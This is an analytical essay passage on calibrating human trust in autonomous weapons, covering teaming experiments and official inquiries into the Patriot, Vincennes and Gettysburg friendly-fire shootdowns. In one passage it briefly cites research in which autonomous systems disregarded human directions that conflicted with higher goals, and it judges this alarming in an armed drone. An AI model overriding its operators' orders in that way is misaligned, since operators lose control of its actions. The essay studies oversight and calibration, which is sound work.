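Weapons are a harder case than Go because the rules of Go define winning. In Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks imagines telling a robot to clear a room of hostile forces. The person giving the order does not know how the robot will move through the room, and does not necessarily know what it will treat as hostile. Not knowing its path may be harmless, but its classification of people as hostile affects who dies. The argument is therefore much stronger against weapons that use open-ended criteria to identify targets than against weapons that only plan their own movements.

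A second way to defend predictability is to limit the weapon to conditions in which it has proved reliable. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), by a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, presents certification as an alternative to human control. According to *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons*, unpredictability affects how, when and where armed forces may use these weapons, but does not support any blanket conclusion about them. On this view, an armed force could certify a weapon for attacking missiles over open sea, and the weapon's crew would need only thin trust.

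This seems right for some missions, so "no routes" to trust is too strong as a general claim. But it gives up part of what armed forces want from autonomy. Danks points out that flexible decision-making across diverse situations makes a self-driving car both valuable and hard to trust. Certification also helps only while the weapon stays within its limits. Danks says engineers are good at building systems that work reliably in particular contexts, but the systems are not necessarily good at detecting which context they are in. If the air fills with dust and the drone does not detect it, the operator is relying on a certificate that no longer applies.

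As a safeguard, Danks would have a person examine the weapon and its context before the mission and decide whether it should start. This works better for a ten-minute attack than for a loitering weapon, whose surroundings may change several times before it strikes. Danks also thinks that nobody in a chain of command would want a truly unpredictable weapon, since whoever deploys it is responsible if it goes wrong. This reluctance should keep such weapons out of service in a disciplined force, provided commanders can identify them.

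The slides distinguish between a weapon's ability to plan and its ability to learn. Only learning makes a weapon's track record outdated, because a drone that plans its attacks with unchanging software is the same machine on every mission.

### Soldiers who have never met

The comparison with comrades has a weakness, because soldiers often trust strangers. A platoon under fire may call for artillery from a battery 20 kilometres away. The platoon does not know the gunners' values or beliefs, only that they have passed a course, hold a rank and follow a procedure. If that is enough to trust a gun crew, testing by the same army might be enough to trust a drone.

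Roff and Danks could reply that a qualification implies much more about a person than about a machine. A gunner who has passed the course may question a target location that falls on a hospital, even if the course never included such a case. Danks writes that people find it relatively easy to understand one another because they reason in roughly similar ways from different beliefs, desires and experiences. A human driver and a self-driving car could both pass a test on avoiding obstacles but react differently to a ball rolling into the road. The driver slows down in case a child follows, while the car might detect only an obstacle and swerve round it at full speed.

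This reply supports only a weaker premise than the original. Soldiers have to assume that a stranger's reasons are broadly like their own, but they don't have to know the stranger's values and dispositions. Even close acquaintance does not prevent disaster. Ramos knew the Rangers whose reports led to the fire that wounded two of the platoon's own men.

The organisation behind a weapon could supply some of what personal acquaintance does not. In *Trust in AI*, a paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, Balis and O'Neill (2022) observe that people who trust a mature AI system will most likely trust its provider too. They consider trust in the surrounding organisation the most difficult part of the problem and arguably the most critical. A soldier could then trust a drone because the army has tested it, just as soldiers trust ammunition. But the soldier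 may be trusting testers who also do not know how the software weighs a house against a launcher.

Mayer reports that people are usually sceptical of strangers and come to trust them gradually, but often expect a new machine to work perfectly and quickly lose trust in it after an error. A platoon may therefore trust a new drone more than a new private in their first week, even though it has better grounds for guessing how the private thinks.

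### Trusting a machine or only relying on it

A more basic objection is that a machine has no reasons for anyone to understand. Scientific American's *The Air Force Wants You to Trust Robots* quotes Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, who asked, "When did machines get intention and awareness". Many philosophers hold that trust involves a belief in the other party's goodwill, which is why a person who breaks it betrays someone and a collapsing bridge does not. On this view, an operator relies on a drone rather than trusting it. "Relying" here means the attitude of counting on the drone as one counts on a bridge, whereas Lee and See use "reliance" for a behaviour.

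Joanna Bryson, a researcher on AI and ethics, writes that "The more you know, the less you need to trust" (Bryson, 2018). She thinks nobody needs trust where they can know for certain who is at fault. In *Reconciling Trust and Control*, McFarland (2022) finds that states discussing autonomous weapons almost never raise the idea of relying on trust, and concentrate on whether people can ensure that the weapons behave in specific, or tightly constrained, ways.

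Bryson's account fits an investigator better than an operator. Knowing who is at fault helps after a strike, but the operator has to decide in the few seconds before it and cannot see what is under the tarpaulin. Bryson adds that trust belongs where people have partial information and some freedom to choose whom they work with. An operator who can let the drone strike or hold it back is in roughly that situation. Control also does not remove the need for trust once a drone is out of radio range.

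Balis and O'Neill use the word "trust" without requiring the trusted system to have motives. They say that trust in AI exists when people have certain expectations of its behaviour "without reference to intentionality or morality". Lee and See's definition does not require motives either. Under both accounts an operator can trust a drone, and the dispute with Sharkey is largely about vocabulary.

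But changing the definition does not answer Roff and Danks's argument, because an expectation about behaviour still needs a basis, and past behaviour may not provide one in a new situation. Balis and O'Neill seem to recognise this, since they want commanders and operators to trust an AI model's inputs, process and purpose as well as its outputs.

Roff and Danks also agree with Sharkey more than it first appears. In their slides, they describe autonomous weapons as "Not mere tools, but not moral agents" and say the weapons have no human beliefs, desires or reasons. This is awkward for their argument, which asks soldiers to understand a weapon's values and beliefs. The best way to reconcile the two is in Danks's interview with Increment, where he treats the key questions as what a system prioritises, how it values the world and which actions are available to it. A drone can have priorities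 in this sense, such as the 20-point penalty for a house, without any experience of caring about them.

On this reading, the two kinds of trust are closer than the argument suggests, because an operator wants to know a drone's priorities mainly to predict what it will do. The two drones have identical records of holding fire near ambulances. An operator who knows that the first drone's planner puts a large penalty on endangering protected vehicles can predict what it will do when a rocket crew parks beside an ambulance, and an operator who knows how engineers trained the second has good reason to worry. Both operators are predicting from the drone's mechanism instead of its record.

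On this reading, trust in a machine still lacks the goodwill that is part of thick trust. If an order is badly worded, a loyal soldier will usually try to do what the commander meant. A drone has no such loyalty, so if its instructions omit ambulances, its operator has to find the gap before launch. Knowing more about the machine's priorities does not remove this difference between trusting a comrade and trusting a machine.

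People seem to react to a robot's choices as they would to a person's. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) found that trust was harder to repair after a partner's choice than after an error, with no difference between human and robot partners. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (Nagy, Khavas and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that moral violations by a robot did more damage to people's moral trust and their willingness to work with it again.

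This reaction makes sense with people, whose bad choices may reveal a lasting disposition, but it could mislead a drone operator. If the drone attacks a launcher beside a house because the penalty was too low, engineers might correct that by changing one number. If it attacks a farm trailer because its recognition network misclassifies pipes as rockets, engineers may need months of new data to fix it. The operator might forgive the second failure sooner because it looks like an honest mistake, although it is more likely to happen again.

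### Handlers, shared training and readable machines

Roff and Danks consider three ways for soldiers to gain the understanding they lack, and suggest that armed forces may need all of them.

One approach is to give each unit a specialist who works closely with the weapon, as a dog handler works with a dog. Mayer describes this soldier as a "liaison officer" who learns the system's logic, so that the others can trust the weapon because they trust the officer. This reduces training, since a platoon of 30 needs one expert instead of 30. But the unit then relies on the knowledge of one person, who may be asleep, wounded or on leave when the drone does something odd. The comparison with dogs also makes drones sound easier to read than they are. A handler can often see fear or excitement in a dog's posture, but a drone shows no comparable signs unless a designer has added a display.

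Another option is to train the weapon with the whole unit, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. Mayer reports their warning that the setting matters, because basic training carries much lower risk than an exercise that simulates a battlefield. Danks argues that people cannot develop interpersonal trust in a self-driving car simply by watching it drive, because they will infer the wrong reasons for what it does. A platoon that watches a drone hold fire near a school bus might conclude that it protects children, when it held fire because the bus was too hot for its thermal camera to classify. Soldiers would need to see the drone's mistakes, and somebody would need to tell them what caused each one.

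The third remedy is to change how armed forces develop and buy weapons, so that everyone involved understands the machines and their uses. Danks has also discussed building self-driving cars that reason in more human ways, so that passengers could interpret them correctly. This would require new algorithms and a massive change in research. Some of the largest gains in machine learning have also come from letting machines solve problems differently from people. Software built on language models can now produce explanations in ordinary words, but an operator would still need evidence that those explanations match what the drone does.

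British defence has taken up a milder version of the argument in *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, a training card produced with Dstl, the defence ministry's research laboratory. The card credits Roff and Danks with proposing better training, transparent design and continuing evaluation, and links each to the ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI. All three are sensible, but the card omits the liaison officer. A ministry could follow its list without any soldier in a platoon knowing the platoon's drone well.

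### Teammates and tools

Roff and Danks ask what soldiers would have to understand before trusting a weapon. Other researchers ask whether machines could earn trust by behaving more like colleagues. In *From 'automation' to 'autonomy'*, de Visser, Pak and Shaw (2018) urge designers to treat people's connection to technology as "akin to a relationship between two humans" instead of one between a human and a tool. They argue that because autonomous systems act on our behalf, they should be able to build trust and repair it after a failure. Many studies of trust repair followed, but a 2022 review found no consistency in its effects, according to *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023).

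The US military has been receptive to the idea. DSIAC's *Overcoming the Barriers to Human-Machine Teams* says the Air Force Research Laboratory aims to move from a "tool-user" to a "peer-peer" framework, with a common language and two-way communication. Konaev and colleagues likewise call human-machine teaming "most basically, a relationship".

Critics object that a team is more than people and machines working on the same task. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *What, Why and When?* says that "team" usually refers to people who share a goal, feel solidarity with one another and try to surpass themselves. A drone doesn't feel solidarity, but supporters can answer with a less demanding definition cited by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Under that definition, a human-AI team needs only people and AI systems whose task requires collaboration and coordination.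 A platoon and its drone could easily meet it, but so could a platoon and a fairly simple automatic gun, so meeting it is a poor reason to use human relationships as a model.

Shaw discusses a related criticism from Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass, who argued in 2007 that machines could not share goals or mental models, or take part in mutual trust. Shaw replies that the technology has advanced, and cites research in which autonomous systems disregarded human directions that conflicted with higher goals. People may value that independence in a colleague, but it is alarming in an armed drone because the operator would have to trust the drone's ranking of goals more than their own order.

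Shaw's team tested the social approach in two experiments with 60 participants each. Participants played Strike Group Defender with a partner they believed to be either human or autonomous. The game was designed to train US Navy personnel to protect ships from missiles. A confederate of the researchers sat at the next computer and posed as the human partner. When the partner was supposed to be autonomous, that computer was on but nobody sat at it.

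In the first experiment, the researchers told half the participants that the partner was a teammate and that they should aim for the best team performance. They told the other half to consider the partner a tool they could direct or bypass. The teammate group gave higher ratings on six of ten measures, including trust, cohesion and confidence. Whether participants thought the partner was human or autonomous made no significant difference to the ratings. The teammate and tool groups' scores did not differ significantly.

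The second experiment compared two kinds of preparation. Half the participants played a cooperative version of Tetris with their partner, and the other half did a formal team-building exercise in which they set goals and clarified roles. The formal exercise led to higher ratings on nine of the ten measures, again including trust, and higher scores on all three performance measures. According to the report's text, participants with an autonomous partner also outscored those with a human one, but a note under the results table gives the opposite order, so it is unclear which group scored higher.

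These results do not show that trust improved performance. Setting goals and clarifying roles could help two players divide the incoming missiles even if they distrusted each other. The first experiment raised trust without this practical help, and scores did not rise. This suggests that the division of work caused the improvement, but the evidence is weak. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large differences, of about three quarters of a standard deviation or more.

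### Why higher trust may be worse calibrated

Neither experiment varied how well the partner played. Calling the partner a teammate raised trust but gave participants no information about its performance, so the increase could have corrected under-trust or created over-trust.

Suppose a drone's "hostile" reports are right 85 percent of the time, and a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a miss, so an operator should rely on a report only if it is at least 90 percent likely to be right. An operator who estimates the reports' accuracy at 85 percent will hold fire, but will strike if a team-building exercise raises that estimate to 92 percent. Over 100 reports, holding fire results in 85 misses, or 85 units of harm, while striking results in 15 wrongful strikes, or 135 units, so the exercise increases the harm by almost 60 percent. If the reports were actually right 95 percent of the time,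 the same change in the operator's estimate would reduce the harm from 95 units to 45.

Another of Shaw's experiments comes closer to testing calibration, because its scoring rules imply a right level of trust. Thirty participants each controlled four drones against enemies heading for a no-fly zone, while an autonomous teammate guarded the neighbouring area with four more. A participant earned 50 points if the teammate destroyed a red enemy in the teammate's area, but only 30 for stepping in and destroying it. If the enemy got through, the participant lost 30 points. If the teammate succeeds with probability q, leaving the enemy alone is worth 50q − 30(1 − q), or 80q − 30, points on average, and stepping in is worth 30 if it always succeeds. Participants should therefore leave the teammate alone if q is above 0.75, and perhaps at lower values too, since stepping in distracts them from their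 own area.

Each participant started with $50 and would lose either $10 or $40 if they missed a set score. Those with $40 at stake stepped in more often and let fewer enemies through, but they did not score significantly higher. Shaw concludes that people may rely too little on automation when stakes are high and give themselves unnecessary work. However, more enemies got through in the teammate's area than in the participants' own, so some of the distrust may have been reasonable. The size of the penalty did not change how good the teammate was, which suggests that fear, like friendliness, can affect an operator's willingness to let a machine act.

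Human-like features can also keep trust high after a machine becomes unreliable. In three experiments by de Visser et al., participants received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Participants kept trusting the more human-like advisers for longer, especially when uncertainty was greater. That resilience would help an operator who might otherwise abandon a good drone after one error. But it would be dangerous if an enemy's new camouflage were slowly making the drone's labels less accurate, because the operator would then need to lose trust quickly. Mayer adds that human-like speech can encourage over-trust and that soldiers have formed unfortunate attachments to bomb-disposal robots. Sharkey thinks people already trust machines too much and wants research on how to keep humans in deliberate control of them, particularly of weapons.

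What operators learn from team building therefore matters more than the warmth it produces. In a session on roles and goals, they could learn that the drone takes 20 points off for a house, that nobody has tested it in dust, and that it will follow a retreating launcher even if a convoy needs protection. Some operators would then trust the drone less, many of them with good reason.

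## Over-trust and under-trust in weapons already fielded

Crews of air-defence weapons have worked with automatic fire control for decades, because missiles can arrive before people can identify them. Official inquiries followed the four mistaken shootdowns below, so we know much about what the crews saw and believed.

| Date | Weapon | Aircraft it shot down | What the crew took it for | Deaths |
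|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1988 | US cruiser *Vincennes* | Iranian airliner | Attacking fighter | 290 |
| March 2003 | US Patriot battery | British Tornado | Missile aimed at the battery | 2 |
| April 2003 | US Patriot battery | US Navy F/A-18 | Ballistic missile | 1 |
| December 2024 | US cruiser *Gettysburg* | US Navy F/A-18 | Anti-ship cruise missile | 0 |

In all four cases, a person fired the weapon or gave an order that led to its launch. The cases are therefore much better evidence of how people use a machine's information than of what a weapon does when nobody is involved.

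### How the Patriot's automatic mode became normal

The Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it waits for an operator to authorise each launch. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls asking one of the contractor's engineers about the origin of the automatic mode's firing logic, and being told that it came from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of error because the alternative was a nuclear strike and few friendly aircraft fly at that height. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly.

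When the Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic to fire at Iraqi Scuds, because ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to take part in each step. Anecdotal reports described close calls with friendly aircraft, but no crew shot one down, and Hawley writes that the Army left the war "very full of itself" about the system. Critics have disputed how many Scuds the Patriot stopped.

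In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about automatic operation, but it had no effect. The Army then reduced its crews' experience and training. The crews of 2003 had therefore inherited a high opinion of the machine, based on a disputed success rate in one short war and some near misses that had hurt nobody.

### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, two British Tornados were returning to an air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, reports that as the second Tornado began its descent, a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a new symbol on their radar display. The symbol indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them.

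The crew sent an Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically with a code. The Tornado did not answer. Its track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so the crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both airmen.

The inquiry found eight contributory factors. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a Tornado descending to land could meet them. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower, to match the missiles Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Its crew had checked the switches and had no reason to think anything was wrong.

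The Patriot battery was still waiting for its communications equipment from the United States. It could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery, which left it with a poorer picture of the airspace. It also lacked the codes for Mode 1, the simpler of the two IFF queries in use, and could make only the encrypted query, Mode 4. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though a transponder without power might not have answered either query.

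The inquiry calls this battery "autonomous", meaning that it was operating alone, cut off from the wider air-defence network. This sense of the word differs from both meanings in US policy. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) seems to use the word the same way when it urges commanders to avoid "autonomous fire units". The briefing separately recommends that crews operate the Patriot manually.

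Trust is part of one of the eight factors. The inquiry found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training did not focus on recognising false alarms. It also found that if this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Sources differ on how long the crew had to decide. The inquiry gives about a minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds. The figures may measure different intervals, such as the time from the first symbol and the time from the final classification, but neither source explains this. A minute might have been enough to call the neighbouring battery, but in 10 seconds the crew could do little except accept or reject the symbol, and their training had given them few grounds for rejecting it.

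US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service (2004). That seems fair. The crew over-trusted the classification because the Army had taught them to, and with better-calibrated trust they would still have had a silent aircraft, a threatening symbol and very little time.

### The F/A-18

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before the system fired again. Hawley writes that they had batteries keep the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

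In April, electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director only meant to prepare for a possible launch. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. While searching for the missile, the interceptor's own radar seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed it.

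According to a 2004 Washington Post article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Central Command's investigators concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. In Hawley's version, the track they fired at was not the aircraft at all. In both versions, people at several posts believed in a missile that did not exist. Agreeing with one another probably reassured them more than it should have, since equipment of the same type can be affected by the same interference.

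Over-trust in the track helped cause this shootdown, but the order that triggered it, to bring the launchers to "ready," was needed only because they had been kept on standby as a precaution against over-trust. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure, a mistake that someone who distrusted the Patriot completely could also have made. Keeping the launchers on standby reduced reliance on the machine only as long as everyone remembered what "ready" would do.

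An Army board recommended formally reprimanding the director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers this judgment hindsight, because the evidence that the track was false looked much stronger to a board that knew about the F/A-18 than it could have to someone with seconds to act.

### Nine right and two wrong

During the 30 days of the invasion, US Patriot units fired on nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18 percent of their 11 engagements were mistakes. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that time (Defense Science Board, 2005), so Patriots shot down one friendly aircraft for about every 20,500 sorties.

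Both figures are correct. They differ because of the base rate, as with the "hostile" reports in the earlier example of the two roads. There were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, and the Patriots had hit them all while making the same two errors, only 0.2 percent of the engagements would have been mistakes. The Board noted that operating the system largely automatically suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to this war. The same trust in the same equipment would have been well calibrated in a mass attack but was too high over Iraq.

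In ten of the 11 engagements, US crews fired at what the computer reported as a ballistic missile, and they were right in nine. In the other, they fired at a reported anti-radiation missile that was actually the Tornado. One case is too few to estimate an error rate, but the Patriot's combat record supported trust only in its identification of ballistic missiles. The crew who shot down the Tornado had no such record for its identification of anti-radiation missiles, which they relied on. In Lee and See's terms, the Army's advice to trust "the system" lacked functional specificity because it did not distinguish between these two functions.

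Even these figures somewhat overstate the computer's accuracy, because they include only the tracks at which crews fired. They omit any aircraft that the computer mislabelled but crews did not fire at.

### How the Army taught its crews to trust

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate. He worried about what he called an "absolute trust in automation" among operators. In his request, he described their work as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic.

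Hawley's team traced the problem well beyond the operators. Designers had automated what they could and left the rest to the crew, without checking whether people could do it. Operational tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft, but developers did not fully correct the fault, and crews did not learn about it in training. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key battery and battalion positions.

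Training made matters worse. The official Army inquiry criticised the "rote drills" that taught crews to carry out a procedure quickly, and called the Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Hawley calls the skill these drills produced brittle, like the computer's logic, because both worked only in situations that somebody had foreseen.

The weakness of IFF was also known before the war. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the war and in many earlier exercises, and said it remained puzzled that the problem had never had enough support to be fixed properly. A former Pentagon director of testing told Government Executive that tests had revealed problems in telling friend from foe as far back as the early 1990s.

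The crews trusted the Patriot more than its performance warranted, but over-trust is only part of the explanation, because the organisation that had evidence of the system's faults did not pass it on. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever the policy on human control.

Afterwards, the Army accepted that the system is not always right, added oversight of firing decisions, and taught crews how to query a classification. A software upgrade in 2006 addressed many of the faults. But during the upgrade's operational test, crews again shot down simulated friendly aircraft too often, under conditions like those of 2003. Hawley was still reporting such incidents in 2017, particularly when a test departed from its script. By then the content of training had changed, but training was not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other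 jobs before they became fully proficient.

### The *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988, the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The airliner was on a routine flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, along a designated commercial route. *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, a later study of the incident, places the plane eight nautical miles from the ship at 13,500 feet when the missiles hit.

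The ship carried Aegis, a system that links radar, computers and missiles. The official inquiry found that the crew had misread what Aegis recorded. It ruled out a malfunction, which many people had first suspected. The airliner was flying slowly and climbing, but the crew concluded that it was descending towards them at the speed of a fighter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. They reported this to the captain, Will Rogers, who ordered two missiles fired.

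The inquiry's explanation was stress, fixation on the task, and what it called an "unconscious distortion of data". The *Vincennes* had clashed with Iranian forces shortly before, and the crew expected an attack. They appear to have interpreted the figures to fit that expectation.

The *Vincennes* crew made a different error from the Patriot crews. In 2003, the Patriot crews acted on a false classification, and more doubt about the machine might have saved the Tornado. The Aegis data on the *Vincennes* were largely correct, and 290 people might have lived if the crew had followed them more closely. Calling this under-trust would be misleading, because nobody decided that Aegis was unreliable and overruled it. The sailors thought they were reporting its data, and Rogers relied on the sailors. If surveyed that afternoon, crew members throughout the ship might have reported high trust in Aegis.

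The terms misuse and disuse do not fit the case well, because both describe how far people rely on a machine's output after reading it correctly. The captain's trust in the crew seems more important. That trust was ordinary and necessary, since a captain cannot personally read every display in a battle, but it meant that one sailor's misreading could reach the person who gave the order.

The inquiry's conclusion that people were at fault also separates the crew from the equipment too sharply. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Report to Show Human Error in Downing of Airbus, ABC Says*, the main Aegis screens did not show a target's speed and altitude, which operators had to call up separately on a smaller screen. To tell whether an aircraft at 12,000 feet is climbing, someone has to compare that reading with an earlier one in the middle of a fight. A system that measures altitude correctly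 can therefore still leave its users with the wrong idea of what an aircraft is doing.

The official response partly acknowledged this. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Navy planned changes to the displays and psychological testing of operators. The newspaper's *Iran Air Incident* also raised the question of whether Aegis crews had enough training in working under stress. Congress's auditors had complained about such training shortly before.

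In the debate about autonomous weapons, people often propose human approval as the remedy for a machine's mistakes. On the *Vincennes*, a human decision was the last step before launch, and the mistake arose after Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner's climb but before that decision. The case does not show that an automatic system would have done better, because recording a climb is much easier than deciding whether an aircraft is hostile.

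### The *Gettysburg* and the meaning of silence

Thirty-six years later, the crew of another Aegis cruiser made an error more like that of the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado. In December 2024 the *Gettysburg* was defending the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces in Yemen were firing drones and missiles at American ships. Early on 22 December, local time, the *Gettysburg* fired at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier. The crew of the first ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The cruiser also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire.

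Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which describes the Navy's investigation, reports that people aboard the *Gettysburg* believed all friendly aircraft had landed. IFF should have identified the jets, and Link 16, a data network, should have shown their positions. But Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening, and IFF was not working properly. The investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working.

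Several watchstanders told investigators that IFF had failed frequently during the deployment, but those on duty that night did not know it was failing at the time, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Their trust lacked temporal specificity, the term the report used for the drone in dust. Knowing that a system often fails is of limited use to someone who has to decide about one track without knowing whether the system is failing now.

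The crews that fired on the Tornado and the F/A-18s treated the lack of an IFF reply as evidence that a track was hostile. The strength of that evidence depends on how often friendly aircraft fail to reply. Suppose that 95 of every 100 tracks near a carrier are friendly, and that hostile missiles never reply. If 1 percent of friendly aircraft fail to reply, a silent track has about a 16 percent chance of being friendly. If a fault raises that failure rate to 30 percent, the chance is about 85 percent. A crew that doesn't know about the fault will therefore treat a track that is probably friendly as probably hostile.

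This is over-trust in the identification equipment rather than in the weapon. An operator might be properly cautious about the missile system and still over-trust the source that either of them uses to identify friendly tracks. IFF is also easy to over-trust because a failure looks exactly like a normal result. The screen shows an aircraft that has not answered, just as it would for an enemy, whereas a failed camera's picture goes dark.

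The Navy held the *Gettysburg*'s captain responsible. Its investigators judged the decision to shoot wrong given all the information available, but they also found that the captain had low awareness of the situation and that the team could not restore it. Several things had reduced that awareness. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. A helicopter landing had reduced the ship's radar coverage until shortly before the launch, and the radar aircraft overhead also had problems.

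Official accounts put different weight on people and equipment. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) includes a summary that attributes the incident to a lack of joint training, backup within the cruiser, and cohesion across the group, and does not mention equipment. Yet a Navy officer told reporters from TWZ and other outlets that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, and another said that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting faults in Aegis. Crews on other ships who read only the summary might conclude that they needed to communicate better, when their own IFF might have had the same fault.

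### Too little trust

Accidents like these make armed forces more cautious, which creates other risks. After the F/A-18 was lost in 2003, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot units in the field, forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively took the Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive before anyone can get permission. Luckily, Iraq fired no more of them. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

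Whether this was under-trust depends on the type of missile. The ban was easy to justify for anti-radiation missiles, because the only engagement had killed two allies, but it is harder to justify for ballistic missiles. Crews had been right nine times out of ten, none of the missiles they engaged had caused any damage, and commanders feared that some might carry chemical warheads. Failing to stop a missile could have killed far more people than a mistaken shot at an aircraft, which would justify acting on less certain reports. A narrower rule might have banned automatic fire at supposed anti-radiation missiles and kept it for ballistic ones. But the F/A-18 had been shot down because of a false ballistic missile track, and the Air Force had no quick way of knowing whether the interference would return.

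Hawley also recognises the danger of under-trust. When many missiles arrive at once, operators who supervise each step too closely can be overwhelmed, and they should let the automation do more. He regards this danger as the reason the Patriot has an automatic mode.

*Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a naval officer's paper for the US Naval War College, makes a stronger case for trusting the weapon system. Montgomery imagines an American destroyer sailing near a Chinese-held reef in peacetime. The crew have set Aegis to require an operator's permission before firing, which Montgomery describes as standard practice. They report incoming supersonic missiles and launch interceptors, but too late. Less than five seconds remain before impact when the call to battle stations goes out, and the ship is lost. Montgomery argues that policymakers have assumed that there will be enough time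 and that human judgment is better than the machine's.

The arithmetic is persuasive, because a missile at three times the speed of sound covers about five kilometres in five seconds, and even a short wait for permission can be fatal. But the story is fiction, and in it the missiles are known to be real. The *Gettysburg* was under attack in a real war, and it mistook friendly aircraft for missiles. Danger makes holding fire riskier, but it doesn't make identification more accurate. A captain who switches to automatic because the threat is high also needs to know whether IFF is working.

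Experiments can help separate the effects of danger from those of a machine's performance. In Shaw's experiment on risk, participants who could lose $40 stepped into their automated teammate's zone more often than those who could lose $10, without scoring significantly higher. Shaw took this as a sign that they relied too little on the teammate.

The scoring rules support part of this reading. Participants could gain at most 60 points by stepping in, if they destroyed a red enemy that would otherwise have got through. They lost 80 points if the distraction let a red enemy through their own zone. Participants who stepped in often therefore risked losing more than they saved.

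But under the rules, participants also earned less for destroying an enemy in the teammate's zone than for leaving it to the teammate. A real force would mainly care whether the enemy got through, and by that measure the participants with $40 at stake performed better. The work Shaw calls unnecessary may have been useful for the defence, even though the score didn't require it.

High stakes may push people towards whichever action seems to protect them, whether that means overriding the machine or obeying it. In the game, people had to step in to avoid losing money, while the Patriot crew had to accept the computer's classification and fire to avoid being killed. The result therefore doesn't show that fear generally makes people distrust machines. The game also involved only thirty people with at most $40 at stake, so it cannot establish how strong this effect is in soldiers.

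Discipline can have a similar effect. The crew that shot down the Tornado was not punished, a board recommended a reprimand after the F/A-18 was shot down, and the *Gettysburg*'s captain lost command about a month after the ship's incident. The Secretary of Defense withdrew the only administrative censure mentioned in his covering letter to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Each decision may have been right on its facts. But if officers come to expect punishment for shooting down a friendly aircraft but not for failing to stop a missile, they have a personal reason to hold fire that is unrelated to the weapon's reliability.

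### What carries over to autonomous weapons

The base rate matters just as much for a drone that searches for targets as it did for the Patriot, but it may be harder to estimate. The Patriot stayed in a known place, where headquarters could at least estimate how many friendly aircraft were flying. A drone that searches for two hours may pass through several areas with different proportions of targets and bystanders.

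Silent failures are also a problem for autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon will often depend on other systems to tell it where friendly forces are, and a lack of warning may mean only that a link is down. In the *Gettysburg*'s case, people who knew the ship could have asked why the returning jets were not showing as friendly. A drone beyond radio range would need some way to notice on its own that information was missing, or instructions to hold fire when its information about friendly forces was old.

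The Patriot's history also suggests that a crew's role can change without anyone deciding to change it. Hawley writes that over 25 years of upgrades, operators gradually moved from controlling the weapon to supervising it, while the Army went on training and testing them much as before. Drones receive software updates far more often. After a series of updates that each seemed minor, an operator who began by choosing each target could end up approving targets the drone selected, and later only watching it select them.

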